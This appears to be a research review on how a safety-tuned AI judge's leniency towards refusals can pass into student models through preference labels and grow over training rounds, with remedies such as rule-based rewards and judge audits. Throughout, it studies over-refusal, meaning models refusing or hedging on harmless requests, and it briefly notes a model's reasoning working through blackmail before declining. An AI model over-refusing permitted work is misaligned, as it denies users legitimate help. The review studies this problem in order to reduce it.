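Dropping the blocked pairs would make this judge look much less cautious than it is. The reward model would also have to generalize to the most dangerous requests from milder ones, where direct answers usually won. The student could then become less careful than the judge, and less careful than the developer intended. Counting blocks as votes for refusal would instead add caution that was not in any of the judge's verdicts.

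Dropping refusals is sometimes reasonable in other kinds of research. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) examined how models edit text written by people, including some hate speech, and excluded every case in which a model refused. Its results therefore describe only the texts the models edited. A developer who drops preference pairs faces the same limitation, but the student will still receive the kinds of request missing from its training data.

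### Comparing versions of one judge

A search found no study that tested the second premise directly, by having the base, helpful-only and safety-tuned versions of one model judge the same refusals and answers.

Bai and colleagues came close to testing this in one respect when they gave pretrained and helpful-only models 438 comparisons to judge, including some in which an evasive response was worse than a harmless and helpful one. But they did not include a safety-tuned version, and they reported how often those models picked the better response overall, not how often the models wrongly preferred the evasive one.

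*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) compares students trained on a judge's labels with students trained on rule-based labels for the same 443 pairs. The students trained on rule-based labels refused fewer harmless requests. However, 71% of their responses to harmless requests reached the length limit, compared with 66% for the other students, so fewer refusals did not necessarily mean more complete answers. The researchers designed this comparison after seeing their main results, and the rule-based method had selected the pairs. Because the comparison replaced the judge altogether, it can't show whether the judge's safety training caused the difference in refusals.

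Researchers avoided safety-tuned models for a related task when they built *OR-Bench* (2024), the set of harmless but risky-sounding prompts. They noticed that judges could call a question about illegal stock trading methods toxic because it contained the word "illegal". To check doubtful prompts, they had Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 answer them and used the answers to decide whether the prompts were really harmful. They chose this model because it had no moderation mechanism, whereas a safety-tuned model would have refused to answer. They did not test whether it was also a less cautious judge.

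Training a helpful-only model rewards it for answering, which may lead it to score refusals lower when it acts as a judge. Part of the difference between it and a safety-tuned judge could then come from the helpfulness training, so the comparison also needs the base model as a reference point. Base models follow instructions poorly, but the multiple-choice format with worked examples that Bai and colleagues used would work for all three versions.

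If all three versions were equally lenient towards refusals, safety training would be an unlikely cause. Having people rate strangers' requests could then help show whether the leniency comes from pretraining or from the judge's third-party role. If only the safety-tuned version were lenient, that would be the first direct support for the second premise. Researchers could run this test without a developer's private models by tuning the other two versions from one open-weight base model.

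## How biased labels change the student, and whether rounds compound

A judge's leniency towards refusals, whatever its cause, matters for training only if the student picks it up. In theory, even a slight bias in the judge can change a student a great deal, and repeated rounds of training can make the change grow. Experiments with other traits support parts of this theory, but no published study appears to have isolated a judge's leniency towards refusals and tested whether it passes to a student.

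### The effect of a small bias

Suppose a student can either refuse a request or answer it, and the two responses are equally good. A biased judge gives the refusal a reward bonus, b. As before, ideal training multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by e^(r/τ) and rescales the results. Dividing the refusal's new probability by the answer's cancels the rescaling and leaves

odds of refusing after training = odds of refusing under the reference model × e^(b/τ).

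The odds are the probability of refusing divided by the probability of answering, so a refusal rate of 10% means odds of 1 to 9.

Suppose a judge picks the refusal in 55% of equally good pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this bias gives refusals a bonus of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. If the penalty weight τ is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of refusal by about 7.4, which raises the refusal rate from 10% to 45%. If τ is 1, the same bias raises it only to 12%.

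The effect of a second round depends on the reference model. If the developer measures drift from the newly trained student, the odds rise by a factor of 7.4 again. If the developer keeps the original reference model, the formula gives the same result as in the first round because its inputs haven't changed.

| Reference model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced by the latest student each round | 10% | 45% | 86% | 98% |
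| Original model kept throughout | 10% | 45% | 45% | 45% |

In this calculation, repeated judging compounds the effect of the bias only if the reference model is also updated between rounds. After n such rounds, the odds have grown by a factor of e^(nb/τ), the same as in a single round with a penalty weight of τ/n. A developer could therefore reach the same 86% in one round instead of two by halving the penalty weight.

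The calculation also assumes soft labels. With hard labels, a judge that leans even slightly towards the refusal in every pair of equally good responses would give refusals a bonus with no upper limit.

### When helpfulness outweighs the bias

Refusals and answers are rarely equally good when the request is harmless. If answering earns an extra reward h for helpfulness, the refusal's net bonus falls from b to b − h. Refusals become more common only if b is larger than h. If h is larger, each round with a moving reference makes them rarer.

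The value of h varies between requests, so refusals can become more common on some while they disappear on others. In another invented example, the judge's bonus is 0.2, τ is 0.1 and the reference model moves each round. For 30% of harmless requests, the student's answers are mediocre and h is 0.1. For the other 70%, h is 0.5.

| Requests | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
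| Answering helps a little (30%) | 10% | 23% | 45% | 69% | 100% |
| Answering helps a lot (70%) | 10% | 0.6% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0% |
| All harmless requests | 10% | 7% | 14% | 21% | 30% |

Helpfulness keeps over-refusal from growing past 30% because refusing never wins on the remaining requests. A developer who measured only the overall rate after one round would see over-refusal fall and miss that it had more than doubled on the first group of requests.

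Pasch's figures suggest that helpful answers usually beat ethical refusals, even when GPT-4o is the judge. On average, GPT-4o's verdicts gave refusals a reward deficit of about 0.48, compared with 1.85 for users' votes. With a weak penalty (τ = 0.1), either deficit would cut a 10% refusal rate to 0.1% or less. With τ = 1, the rate would fall to 6% under GPT-4o's verdicts and 2% under users' votes. So with a weak penalty, a student trained on the judge's verdicts would refuse more than one trained on users' votes mainly on requests where the judge prefers the refusal and users don't.

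The supply of useful pairs also limits growth. If the student writes both responses and refuses with probability p, the share of pairs with one refusal and one answer is 2p(1 − p). That share is 18% when the student refuses 10% of the time, 50% at a refusal rate of 45%, and 24% at 86%. A pair of refusals gives the student no information about whether to refuse, so in a training run with a fixed number of pairs, growth may slow once most responses are refusals. Mixed pairs are also rare when the student almost never refuses, so a judge's bias can have little effect on such a student.

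### Traits that pass through a judge's labels

The third premise is that labels carry the judge's preference into the student. Researchers have tested an extreme version of this, using traits with no apparent connection to the text being judged. This transfer of traits through seemingly unrelated data is called subliminal learning.

In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) used two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, one as the student and one as the judge. The student received the start of a number sequence and wrote five continuations. The judge had a system prompt saying that it loved either cats, lions or pandas. For each continuation, the researchers calculated how much more probable it was under that prompt than under a neutral one. They labelled the continuation with the largest increase as preferred and the one with the smallest as rejected.

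They then trained one student on these labels and another on the same pairs with the labels swapped, and had both choose a favourite animal from a list of five. After DPO, the first student's preference for the judge's animal was higher than the second's by 13.3 points for cats, 13.2 for lions and 1.4 for pandas. Since the two students saw the same pairs, the difference must come from the labels.

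Developers rarely judge responses this way. Subtracting the neutral score removes nearly everything else the judge would reward, including quality. The researchers also tried a more ordinary judge, which read two continuations and named the one it preferred. When only the system prompt made this judge biased, the student trained on its labels favoured the animal more than the swapped student did on 0% of the test questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. The expected figure without any transfer is about 50%, so the students tended to move away from the judge's preference. When the judge was also fine-tuned to love the animal, the students moved towards its preference for lions and pandas, but not for cats.

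Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to normal practice by using the judge's full score as the reward. They trained students with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method in which the student makes several attempts at each prompt and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. The students, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, wrote lists of invented words or of numbers. The judge was a copy of the student's own model with a favourite animal, and it scored each list by the probability it assigned to the text. Each run was paired with another that started from the same weights but used a judge with a different favourite. Comparing the two runs separated the effect of the animal from everything else the student learned.

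The researchers tested 48 designs, combining two students, two ways of biasing the judge, two kinds of text and six pairs of animals. They excluded two designs because the student's lists broke the rules too often. In 18 of the other 46, the student shifted towards its judge's animal by a statistically reliable amount. The shifts were small, and in the largest, the relative probability of the two animals' names differed between the twins by a factor of about 1.18. The students' actual answers changed in only two designs, and that result is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of designs tested.

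Kim and Choi's experiment establishes that the difference between the twin judges' rewards caused the transfer. In two designs, they removed only the part of the reward on which the judges differed, and the transfer disappeared even though the students changed as much as before in other ways.

The transfer also depended on the judge being the student's own model. None of the 46 designs met the criterion when the judge came from the other model family, and neither did any of 16 tests with larger judges, some of them from the student's family. Those judges' scores still reflected the favourite animal, but the judges scored different lists highly, and reinforcing those lists did not reliably move the student towards the animal.

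### Rude, harsh and persuasive judges

Kim and Choi then replaced the animals with ways of speaking that developers might not want. They told one judge that it liked rude answers and its twin that it liked polite ones. The other two contrasts were harsh versus gentle and persuasive versus neutral. The students still wrote only invented words or numbers. Each of the 12 designs had 40 pairs of runs.

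The table gives the standardised effect on the student's stated preference about its own manner at the end of training. Positive values mean the student moved in the judge's direction, and asterisks mark statistically reliable results.

| The judge likes answers that are | Llama, words | Llama, numbers | Qwen, words | Qwen, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rude rather than polite | −0.06 | −0.01 | 0.20 | −0.57* |
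| Harsh rather than gentle | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.95* | 0.62* |
| Persuasive rather than neutral | 0.10 | 0.51* | 0.42* | −0.41* |

Six designs showed a reliable effect at the end of training, but in two the student had moved away from the judge's preference. In a seventh, a judge biased towards rudeness made Qwen ruder partway through training, but the effect then faded. The reversals occurred because the lists that pushed the student towards the judge's preference early in training pushed it away from that preference later, once the student had changed.

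A large standardised effect can accompany a small change in behaviour. The researchers also used the probabilities of each student's possible answers to calculate which manner it would choose. Where these choices followed the judge, they shifted by at most one percentage point.

These results come closest to a test of hidden caution, since caution is partly a trait of manner, like rudeness and harshness. They suggest that a cautious judge might make a student slightly more cautious even while scoring unrelated text. But they also show that a judge can change a student without making the student more like itself.

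### Why visible caution passes on more easily

A judge's preference for refusals can pass to the student without any of these coincidences, because a refusal is visible in the response. When a judge picks a refusal over an answer, training on that label makes refusals more common. A judge from any model family can do this, so the lack of transfer between families in Kim and Choi's experiment doesn't show that a preference for refusals would also fail to transfer. The signal from refusals is also likely to be much stronger. The favourite animal accounted for between 0.4% and 4% of the judges' total effect in that experiment, whereas a refusal and an answer to the same request differ in almost everything.

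Some evidence suggests that visible preferences pass through labels. In the study of preference leakage, students trained on a judge's choices gained a small advantage with that judge, and over-trained students in Constitutional AI picked up reassuring boilerplate. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) found that a habit can spread even when raters don't favour it, if the student's better responses happen to show it.

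Caution can also spread from the requests the judge labelled to requests it never saw. The formula for ideal training treats each request separately, but a student uses the same parameters for all of them. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) shows how the wording of justified refusals can lead a model to refuse harmless requests. Kim and Kim fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples, and varied only how the safety examples were written. A typical safety example began with a stock refusal, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and then explained the reason.

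The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B. Two test sets contained harmless requests that sound risky, and two contained harmful requests.

| Safety responses used in training | Harmless requests answered (XSTest / OKTest) | Harmful requests answered (AdvBench / MaliciousInstruct) |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then the reason | 39% / 41% | 2% / 2% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% / 44% | 3% / 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then the reason | 44% / 46% | 2% / 4% |
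| One of 15 differently worded refusals, then the reason | 55% / 55% | 2% / 2% |
| Reason only | 71% / 60% | 2% / 6% |
| Reason that names the requested action | 80% / 72% | 4% / 5% |

Removing the stock refusal greatly reduced over-refusal but slightly increased compliance with harmful requests. The friendly opening caused almost as much over-refusal as the stock refusal did, which suggests that the main problem was starting every safety response with the same phrase. The model apparently learned to link that phrase with risky-sounding words.

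Another test supports this explanation. Kim and Kim added the stock refusal to a response only when the request contained one particular word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless requests containing it, down from 88%. Its answer rates for "drug", "kill" and "steal" changed by no more than two points, although the rate for "money" also fell.

All 256 safety examples involved requests that raised safety concerns. So a judge that preferred refusals only when they were justified could still teach over-refusal if the refusals it chose all opened the same way. This is an inference, because Kim and Kim trained their models to imitate written responses rather than to learn from preference labels. Preference labels also show the student what to avoid, which could weaken or strengthen the effect.

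### Growth over repeated rounds

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested almost exactly the two cases in this section's first table. They gave a small model a trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical tone, then trained it with repeated cycles of DPO. In each cycle, the preferred responses came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model. There was no judge, so the labels always favoured the latest model, as if users consistently liked it better.

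When each cycle continued from the latest model and used it as the reference, the optimism and the mystical tone usually grew, in some runs to an extreme. When each cycle restarted from the original model, traits mostly persisted or faded. They grew in only one restarted configuration, which combined a large dataset with a constant learning rate, and they stopped growing after the second cycle. The formula predicts this pattern.

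The experiment is closer to a worst case than to a normal pipeline. A slightly biased judge would choose the response from the model with the trait 55% of the time, but this experiment labeled that response as the better one every time. Every pair also set the latest model against the original, so the contrast between the two responses never faded as it would if the student wrote both. None of the traits was a tendency to refuse. The experiment measured each trait with only 12 questions, and GPT-4o mini scored the responses.

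Traits rarely grew when each new model simply imitated the previous one's text. When models learned from documents written by their predecessors, growth occurred in 12 of 270 runs. In experiments with chat responses, superstitious optimism grew in some runs that started with 24 examples of it, but almost disappeared with 26. When a trait grew, the text usually deteriorated, in one case into strings of emojis. After repeated DPO, the responses stayed mostly coherent, though their sentences became very short. A developer could therefore miss a growing trait more easily in preference training than in imitation.

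Magistrali and colleagues also ran a second round, where the trained students wrote new number sequences for the same judge to label. The table shows how much more students preferred the judge's animal when trained on the judge's labels than when trained on swapped labels.

| Animal | Imitation, round 1 | Imitation, round 2 | DPO, round 1 | DPO, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.2 | 1.9 | 13.3 | 8.2 |
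| Lion | 2.3 | 3.7 | 13.2 | 9.6 |
| Panda | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

The effect grew when students imitated the preferred sequences and shrank when they learned through DPO, the reverse of what Roe and colleagues found. Two rounds with three animals are too few to explain the difference, though the hidden signal may have been harder to find in sequences written by a student that had already changed. The result is still evidence that a second round of biased labels doesn't always add to the first.

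OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a clearer example of growth, in which the company's commercial models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and the pattern became more noticeable with GPT-5.4. The company traced it to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, that reward scored responses that mentioned the creatures higher than other responses to the same task.

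The habit spread beyond that personality. During training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with or without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI found many examples of the words in the data it had used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, and it believes reusing models' own responses reinforced the habit. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

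This is the best real-world evidence that a small, unintended reward can lead to a growing habit across several models. However, OpenAI changed many other things between models, so it isn't a controlled test, and the company doesn't say whether a language model calculated the reward. Unlike an unnecessary refusal, a stray mention of a goblin hardly makes an answer less useful, so no reward for helpfulness discouraged it, and at first nobody was measuring it. Unnecessary disclaimers are closer to goblins in this respect than unnecessary refusals are.

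### When the student becomes the next judge

In all these cases, the source of the bias stayed the same from round to round, but the bias can change if the student becomes the next judge. The 2024 paper *Self-Rewarding Language Models* introduced a training loop of this kind, in which a model grades its own responses, learns from the resulting pairs through DPO, and then grades the next set.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simplified version, in which the reward for a response is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it. Putting that reward into the formula for ideal training, with the current model as the reference, gives

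new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + 1/τ).

Each round makes probable responses more probable and improbable ones rarer. The loop therefore has no built-in bias towards caution, but it is biased towards responses with fixed wording. Suppose a student refuses 10% of the time, always in the same words, and otherwise gives one of 1,000 equally likely answers. The refusal has a probability of 0.1 and each answer 0.0009. With τ at 1, one round squares these probabilities and then rescales them, which raises the refusal rate to 93%. If the refusals were as varied as the answers, so that every response was equally probable, the rate would stay at 10%.

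Kim and Choi observed a milder form of this effect. Their judges scored text by its probability. When a judge was a copy of the student's model, its scores almost perfectly matched the student's probabilities. Training on those scores pushed the student towards its most typical outputs.

A judge that grades responses in words, as most do, doesn't necessarily favour probable text so strongly. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reports that its model improved at both following instructions and judging over successive rounds, but predicts that the gains will eventually level off. *CREAM* (2024) reports that the gains may shrink after several rounds for smaller models, of around 7 billion parameters, and suggests that this is because bias accumulates in the model's own rewards. These results concern overall quality, so they don't show whether caution is among the biases that accumulate.

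A model's bias towards its own work can grow even without training. *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) studied models that repeatedly criticised and revised their own outputs. In translation, constrained writing and mathematical reasoning, the models' estimates of their work's quality rose faster than the quality itself, so they increasingly overrated it. GPT-4 and Gemini were more resistant in translation but not immune. Something similar may have happened when the model in Constitutional AI revised its answer about shoplifting until the answer included concerns about young children. Researchers who see caution increase in a self-judging loop would therefore need to check whether training or repeated revision caused the increase.

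### Over-refusal across model generations

Published figures do not show successive models from the same developer refusing more and more harmless requests, the pattern one might expect if AI judging made caution grow in practice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, compares several recent models on the same requests. These requests cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. The table lists the models roughly from oldest to newest. The first and last columns show results through the API, without a system prompt.

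| Model | Harmless requests refused, API | Harmless requests refused, claude.ai | Harmful requests handled safely, API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 96.94% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.03% | not available | 97.09% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.67% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.34% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 94.67% |

The newest model refused no harmless requests through the API and gave more undesirable responses to harmful ones, so it was, if anything, less cautious than its predecessors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, likewise describes that model's over-refusal rate as among the lowest of any recent model. Lambert also observes that over-refusal has become less prominent since 2023.

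Some of the remaining caution comes from sources other than preference training. Every model available on claude.ai refused harmless requests more often there than through the API, and the main difference between the two tests was the website's system prompt. The tests also left out the separate classifiers that Anthropic runs alongside its released models. Those classifiers still block some harmless cybersecurity work, and users may well take this for over-caution in the model.

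These figures are a weak test of the fourth premise, that repeated rounds make caution grow. They cover one developer over a few months, and Anthropic changes its tests too often to combine rates from different system cards into a longer series. They also don't show how much each model's training relied on AI judges, or whether each model started from the previous model's parameters. A developer that measures over-refusal before every release can correct it, so biased labels might never affect the published rate.

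When the starting rate is very low, growth can also be hard to detect at first. With the bias in the first example and a moving reference model, a refusal rate of 0.01% would rise to 0.07% after one round, 0.6% after two and 4% after three, by which point the growth would be hard to miss.

The published rates also cover only refusals, so they would not show a change in how often models express doubt. Roe and colleagues suggest that human graders may reward excessive hedging and that repeated preference training could amplify it. The judges and reward models tested so far have mostly penalised hedges, which would train students to hedge less. Two of Anthropic's observations fit that prediction. Opus 5 surprisingly often stated an answer confidently when it was unsure, and Mythos 5.1 declined to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5, giving more correct and more incorrect answers.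 Neither observation shows that a judge's labels were responsible, since many other parts of training could make a model more willing to guess.

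## Ways to keep a judge's caution out of the labels

Developers can try to reduce unnecessary caution in the labels by changing the judge, asking it narrower questions, adding a reward that offsets its caution, or combining several judges. Most tests of these remedies compared whole training methods, so they are better evidence of whether a method reduced over-refusal than of whether it corrected a biased judge.

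### Helpful-only graders

OpenAI has trained students with a judge that had no safety training. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) used a helpful-only model to answer yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it refuses, apologises, criticises the user or contains disallowed content. Written rules then rank the combinations of answers. If the request calls for a refusal, a brief and polite one ranks above a judgmental one, and both rank above compliance. If the request is harmless, compliance ranks above refusal.

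The total reward for response y to prompt x is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) + Σ wᵢ φᵢ(x, y).

Here r comes from a reward model fitted to human judgments of helpfulness alone, φᵢ is mostly the probability the judge gives to statement i, and wᵢ is that statement's weight. The researchers fitted the weights so that the total reward would rank synthetic responses as the rules require.

The researchers compared the resulting student with one trained only for helpfulness and one trained on additional safety labels from people. For the first two columns of figures, members of the research team rated responses without knowing which model wrote them. For the last column, Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier, rated responses to unsafe requests from real chat logs.

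| Student | Responses without disallowed content | Harmless requests answered | Responses to unsafe requests rated safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only for helpfulness | 93.6% | 98.1% | 85.7% |
| Human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 98.8% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 95.2% |

Training with rule-based rewards produced somewhat less safe models than training with human labels, but avoided most of the over-refusal. The safety differences look small in the first column because it also includes responses to harmless requests.

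The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a helpful-only judge, because the rules and how they were used in training also differed. The mix of examples in the human data mattered too. The first student trained on it refused every harmless test request, because the data contained three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones. Adding examples of bad refusals fixed the worst of the problem. A developer could create the same imbalance with an unbiased AI judge, and replacing the judge would not correct it.

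The method needed little human labelling, but the researchers still had to write the rules, label 518 responses and revise the judge's prompts by hand. It also needed a capable judge. The smallest judge they tried answered 44% of the questions correctly, compared with 94% for the largest, and students trained with larger judges over-refused less. According to The Decoder's *Rule-Based Rewards*, OpenAI said it had used the method since the launch of GPT-4.

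### Whether a less cautious judge misses harm

The main objection to this remedy is that a judge without safety training may fail to recognise harm. Mu and colleagues chose a helpful-only judge because it "showed higher precision when labeling disallowed content". Precision is the share of flagged responses that contain such content, so a smaller share of this judge's flags were false alarms. But precision doesn't measure how many harmful responses a judge misses, and a judge can often raise it by flagging fewer responses.

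The students' safety results are indirect evidence of how much harm the helpful-only judge missed. Llama Guard 2 rated 95.2% of the rule-based student's responses to unsafe requests as safe, up from 85.7% for the student trained only for helpfulness, so the judge must have recognised a good deal of harm. When the researchers set much heavier weights by hand, a student became about as safe as the one trained on human labels and still over-refused much less. At least part of the remaining safety gap therefore came from how heavily the reward counted harm, not from the judge failing to recognise it.

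Safety training can also stop a judge from labelling harm at all. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to describe 200 prompts by filling in a fixed list of attributes. For 8 of the 22 harmful prompts about self-harm, the model refused or wrote a supportive message instead. It completed the list for every other prompt.

These results count against the view that a judge must be inclined to refuse harmful requests in order to recognise them. They don't establish that helpful-only judges recognise harm as well as safety-tuned ones do. Researchers would need to compare which harmful responses the helpful-only and safety-tuned versions of the same model miss.

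### Judges from another model family

Using a judge from a different model family than the student is simpler, because it needs no special model. It should reduce any preference for familiar wording, but that preference is often small. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that Gemma chose its own family's output 3.8 points more often than other judges did, Llama 2.6 points more often, and Qwen 2.8 points less often.

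Switching to a judge from a different model family will not solve the problem if that judge is also lenient towards refusals, as both of Pasch's judges were. With ties excluded, switching from GPT-4o to Llama 3 70B would have removed only a quarter of the gap between judge and users on ethical refusals.

Developers can also have a second model review the first judge's verdicts. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) tested this for biases such as deference to authority or to a majority. It found that a reviewer from the judge's own model family was not enough, and that the best reviewer from another family depended on the bias. A developer worried about refusals would therefore need to test reviewers on refusals.

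### Narrower questions

A judge asked which response is better must decide how much weight to give caution. If developers ask it only whether a response refuses, they make that decision themselves. Mu and colleagues observed that models were more accurate when answering specific questions like this than when rating responses against a long policy.

Judges also agree more about refusal than about harm. Al Hasan and Biswas had a Llama judge and a Qwen judge assess the same responses. The judges' estimates of over-refusal were almost perfectly correlated across models and benchmarks (r = 0.990), but their estimates of harmful compliance were much less correlated (r = 0.356). The Llama judge found harmful compliance in 0.11% of one model's responses to toxic prompts, and the Qwen judge in 1.12%. They disagreed most over partial disclaimers and indirect help. Asking a narrow question may therefore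 remove much of a judge's discretion about refusal, but less of it about harm.

The wording of the question can also guard against misleading apologies. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) used an evaluation prompt that counts a response as a refusal only if it both declines and fails to deliver what the user asked for, so an apology followed by a full answer would not count. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) told its judge to assess the content and ignore any claims a response makes about its own safety, and asked about helpfulness separately. More detailed criteria can also help. In *SAVeR²* (2026), written guidelines for each response brought a judge's scores closer to those of human annotators.

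OpenAI adopted separate scores for GPT-5. As Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, one reward model scores how far a response follows the safety policy, and another scores its helpfulness. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the reward is

reward = helpfulness × safety.

The student gets no reward for a seriously unsafe answer, however helpful, and little reward for a refusal that helps nobody, even if it is completely safe. This encourages the student to give whatever help the policy allows.

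The researchers compared this method with training that rewarded correct refusals, holding the model's design and the rest of its training constant. People who had not seen OpenAI's policy rated responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They judged 90% of the new student's responses safe and 87% of the other student's. They found the new student more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The new method also changed the written examples the student first imitated, so the separate scores may not account for all the improvement.

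Separate scores can still carry a judge's caution. Suppose a direct answer to a harmless question deserves 0.9 for helpfulness, while a refusal with a referral gets 0.4 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. If the two scores are multiplied, the refusal gets a higher reward whenever the judge scores the direct answer below 0.44 for safety. Caution can also enter through the helpfulness score, which gives credit for well-reasoned refusals. But separate scores let a developer see which one is wrong and correct it. Narrow criteria don't remove every bias either. Awuni and colleagues cite a 2026 study that found judges favored models from their own family even when they followed a rubric.

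### Rewards that oppose unnecessary refusals

Another option is to leave the judge unchanged and penalise the student for refusing harmless requests. In the formula for ideal training, a penalty equal to the judge's bonus for refusals would cancel that bonus. But the bonus varies between requests, so a single penalty will be too weak for some and too strong for others. Someone also has to separate the harmless requests from the harmful ones first, because penalising the refusal of a harmful request that looks harmless would teach the student to comply with it.

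Kim and Kumar (2026) used such a penalty in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*. On harmless requests, the reward for their student, SEAR-1.5B, is the average of a reward model's score and GPT-5-mini's verdict on whether the response refuses. The competing rewards in the title apply to harmful requests. SEAR-1.5B reasons in writing before it answers, and one reward encourages the reasoning to explore how to comply, while the other encourages a safe final answer. The researchers hoped that considering harmful readings of a request would make the student better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

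They measured safety as the share of attacks the student withstood, and compliance as the share of harmless but risky-sounding requests it answered. They combined the two as

score = √((safety² + compliance²) / 2).

SEAR scored 0.930, compared with 0.892 for a student rewarded only for safe answers on harmful requests and 0.910 for one that received both rewards but without separating the reasoning from the answer. When the researchers forced harmful reasoning into the start of a response, SEAR's answers to one set of harmful requests scored 0.901 for safety, compared with 0.869 for the student rewarded only for safe answers.

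Over-refusal is hard to judge from the combined score alone. A student with 93% on both measures would score 0.930, and so would one with perfect safety that refused about 15% of harmless requests. More importantly, all three students trained with the same penalty for refusing harmless requests, so SEAR's advantage is evidence for rewarding harmful reasoning but doesn't show how much the penalty helped.

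The method also has a serious drawback: it may expose harmful content to anyone who can read the model's reasoning. In one example, SEAR's reasoning works through how to blackmail someone before the answer declines. The reward model for harmless requests, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, penalised hedged answers in tests by Fein and colleagues, so a student trained this way could admit doubt less often as well as refuse less often.

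### Juries

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested whether a majority vote among several judges is more reliable than a single judge. One jury contained the larger models from each family, and another contained the smaller ones. For the third jury, they chose Command R Plus because it resisted misleading wording, and Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B because they agreed well with people and had opposite biases about the order of the responses.

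The juries agreed with human safety labels 70% or 71% of the time, which is better than most individual judges but no better than the best one. The third jury was the least sensitive to changes in wording and order, though apologies and order still affected its verdicts.

The jury's membership helps explain why apologies still worked. Apologies barely affected Command R Plus's judgments, but the other two judges favoured them and could outvote it. Command R, the only judge that clearly marked apologies down, was not on this jury.

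A majority vote can even strengthen a bias that its members share. Suppose each of three judges independently picks the refusal in 55% of equally good pairs. At least two of them will pick it in

0.55³ + 3 × 0.55² × 0.45 = 57.5%

of pairs. Averaging the judges' votes into a soft label would keep the figure at 55%. If the judges picked the refusal 70%, 50% and 30% of the time, the majority would pick it in exactly half the pairs. A jury therefore needs members with opposing biases about refusals, and developers can find them only by measuring each judge. Every extra member also adds to the cost of each label.

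### Labels with a recorded derivation

Explicit rules can also replace the judge's final verdict. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, a language model records the topic of each prompt and whether it asks for a method or for step-by-step instructions. It also records whether each response refuses or gives substantive information. Eight fixed rules turn these attributes into one of five verdicts, ranked from best to worst:

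1. helpful compliance
2. justified refusal
3. partial compliance
4. unjustified refusal
5. harmful compliance

The response with the better verdict becomes the preferred one. In one pair, the prompt asked for examples of boring and entertaining advertising by lawyers. One response discussed them and the other declined. The model had recorded the topic as benign, so the answer got the better verdict under the rules. Anyone who disagrees with a label can trace it to a particular attribute, rule or ranking.

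The researchers also had the same language model judge the responses directly, and it reversed 93 of the 443 rule-based labels. Students trained on the rule-based labels refused 40.5% of harmless but risky-sounding prompts, compared with 45.6% for students trained on the judge's labels. They refused toxic prompts at nearly identical rates, 85.0% and 84.8%. This is some of the most direct evidence that changing the labels alone can reduce over-refusal without detectably reducing refusals of toxic prompts. However, the result is exploratory, and the rules had selected the pairs.

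The attributes can be wrong even when the derivation is recorded. Compared with a panel of six people, the model wrongly marked requests as asking for step-by-step instructions 43 times and never missed one that did. On a sensitive topic, that error can cause an unjustified refusal to be labelled as justified. The rules are cautious too, since they count any substantive answer to a request for a method on a sensitive topic as harmful compliance, even if the answer offers a safe alternative. The labels can therefore still pick up the model's caution through the attributes and the authors' caution through the rules.

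### Auditing a judge before use

All these remedies are easier to choose once a developer knows what a particular judge favours. Overall agreement with people is not enough. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that judges had quite different preferences, and warned that accuracy against human labels can hide them. An audit should instead use matched pairs, which differ as little as possible except in caution:

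1. Collect harmless, harmful and borderline requests. Have several people classify each one, and report disputed requests separately.
2. Write a direct answer to each request. Make copies that add only an apology, a moral warning or a hedge, and one that adds a neutral sentence of similar length. The neutral copy shows whether the judge is reacting to caution or just to extra text.
3. Write an ethical refusal and a technical refusal of each request, similar in length and tone. Compare each with the direct answer.
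4. Show the judge every pair in both orders, using the exact prompt planned for training. Record ties and missing verdicts.
5. Give people the same pairs and instructions, and compare their choices with the judge's.

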